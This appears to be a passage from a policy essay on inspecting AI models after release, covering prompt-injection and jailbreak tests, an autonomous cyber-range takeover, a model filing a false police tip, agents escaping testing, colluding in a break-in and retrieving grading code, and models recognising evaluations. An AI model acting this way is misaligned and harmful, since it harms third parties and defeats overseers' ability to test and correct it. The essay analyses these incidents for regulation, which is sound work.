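One part of the study tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the American models. In another part, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

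CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign models. Still, the differences are probably too large to depend on small choices in the tests. CAISI could not order DeepSeek to fix anything, and people who had downloaded the models could keep using them. The findings were useful mainly to customers, who could choose another model or avoid giving a DeepSeek agent access to their email.

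The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. On December 1, 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practice attacks. Zero Energy imitated the network of a well-protected company, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

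Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also tested the models without the safeguards ordinary customers encounter, to measure what they could do if those safeguards failed.

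The result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for cyber ability, the highest level on the company's scale. AISI cannot order a recall, so any further limits on the models depend on OpenAI or on a government with the power to impose them.

Running such a test is cheap. A hundred runs at $168 each would cost about $17,000, less than West Virginia University received for each car it tested. Designing the network presumably costs far more, but the designers can reuse it on the next model.

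### How long detection takes

During an Anthropic evaluation in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it may have done little harm.

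Anthropic described this and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This correction was sensible and came quickly once the company knew about the problem, but the company had taken a long time to discover it, even though the model was running in its own tests.

A two-month delay would be very short for a drug regulator, but it is a sixth of the life of a hosted model that is useful for one year. In the residual-harm model, with an 80% chance of detection and a correction that reaches every user, inspection with a two-month delay prevents 0.8 × 5/6, or 67%, of the harm. The remaining 33% is slightly more than the 30% left by channel control in the same example.

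Incident reports can shorten the delay only if companies file them. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped from testing in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Hugging Face break-in came to light much sooner, and OpenAI confirmed it within the month. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

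California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the break-in about four months earlier. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is liability in Shavell's sense. Its advantage over the EU's approach is that a court can usually decide who is responsible for harm without asking whether the product was already on sale. But the suit came after the agents had broken in, and it may take years. A court order could improve OpenAI's later tests, and the threat of damages might make other developers more careful.

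### When a model recognizes the test

Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, because test questions often look different from the questions real customers ask.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

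A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. But if it behaved better whenever it recognized one, the effect on the results could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, recognizes 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, underestimating the problem by a factor of five. Running more tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

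A bad result is therefore usually more informative than a good one. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Even if the model suspected a test, it still misbehaved. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might do things it would not do to a real company. But some of the models' escapes this year had real victims, so testers cannot dismiss the danger as role-play.

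Agents may also interfere with the test. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has said that five agents later changed settings on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. Testers can no longer assume that scores are protected from the model being tested.

### Copies that differ from the one tested

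Like approval before sale, inspection after release can miss changes made after the test. Customers can modify a model, and the provider of a hosted model can update it overnight.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so a person who does only that would not take on the original developer's duties. A lower threshold would cover more people who remove safeguards, but it would also cover thousands of hobbyists and small companies with harmless projects, and the AI Office has only 36 evaluators.

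The first test is still useful, because a modified copy usually keeps most of the original's abilities. AISI's findings about what a model can do should therefore remain roughly valid even if someone removes its safeguards. Findings about how well a model refuses harmful requests go out of date much more easily. Inspectors could rerun a set of automated tests after each major update, at least for hosted models, where the provider knows when it has made one.

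### When nobody can act on a finding

If AISI found a dangerous ability in published weights, the Commission could use Article 93 to request a recall, but the developer could not recall copies people already had. The EU's new ban on intimate-image systems partly accounts for this, since the corrective measures expected of a developer depend on how it released the system.

The finding can still serve as a warning. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. If the gap stayed the same, open models could match GPT-6.2 Astra's December performance between April and July 2027. Companies could use that time to repair their systems, perhaps with help from the closed model.

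AISI warns against using its result in this way. Its analysis covered closed models up to February 2026, and the institute says the analysis does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that came later. The warning period might therefore be longer, but a regulator would be unwise to count on that.

### Surprise tests, usage records and the largest providers

Inspectors can make tests harder to recognize by not announcing them. When the Commission makes a request under Article 91 or 92, it tells the developer what it is investigating and when it wants an answer. But the amended Act gives the AI Office the powers of an ordinary product-safety authority over the AI systems it supervises, and EU law allows such authorities to buy samples under a cover identity. An inspector could open a ChatGPT account and use it like any other customer.

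An inspector can use a false name to hide who is asking, but the questions may still look like a test. The inspector would have to write realistic tasks, with the typos and irrelevant details that real requests contain. That takes more work than running a published benchmark, and each task becomes less useful once developers have seen it.

Usage records avoid the problem because the conversations in them are real. They also help inspectors find rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an inspector needs to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No team of testers could write that many realistic tasks by hand, but a popular service produces that many conversations quickly, and software could do the first reading. Anthropic's September report on misuse relied on this kind of monitoring.

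Inspecting chatbot transcripts raises a privacy objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would be horrified if a government could read what they wrote. To protect them, the provider could remove names, or run the inspector's software on its own computers and pass on only the suspicious cases. The second method exposes fewer conversations but requires more trust in the provider. Neither works for open-weight models that people run on their own machines, since the developer has no records to share.

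Burnat and Davidson give an economic reason for letting outsiders check AI vendors. In their model, a vendor meets only the minimum standard of openness that customers demand, because more openness costs money and makes violations easier to find. The vendor reduces harm only as far as the risk of punishment makes it worthwhile. Customers monitor less when switching to another vendor is expensive, because they can do little about what they find.

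In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is hard and there are no independent audits, and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The numbers are invented, and the last case assumes that audits threaten the vendor as much as certain detection would, though by the paper's formula a little over 40% of that threat would be enough to reach zero. The model supports independent inspection as long as the evidence can lead to a penalty, which most of the evaluation bodies Schwab and colleagues studied could not provide.

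With so few staff, the AI Office might do best to concentrate on the largest providers. It has 36 evaluators, so it could assign about one to each of 30 companies or seven to each of five. Seven would be enough to test a company's new releases and follow up on the answers. A few providers probably account for most use of hosted models, so a fault at one of them could affect hundreds of millions of people.

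An AI provider's size is a poorer guide for inspectors than ATF's crime-gun traces, because it reflects how many people use a model but not how dangerous the model is. A small developer that publishes a capable model could do more damage than a large one with good safeguards. Regulators could eventually use incident reports to decide whom to inspect. The AI Incident Database, which Schwab and colleagues cite, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. However, many of the companies with the most to report will have no duty to report incidents under Article 73 until December 2027.
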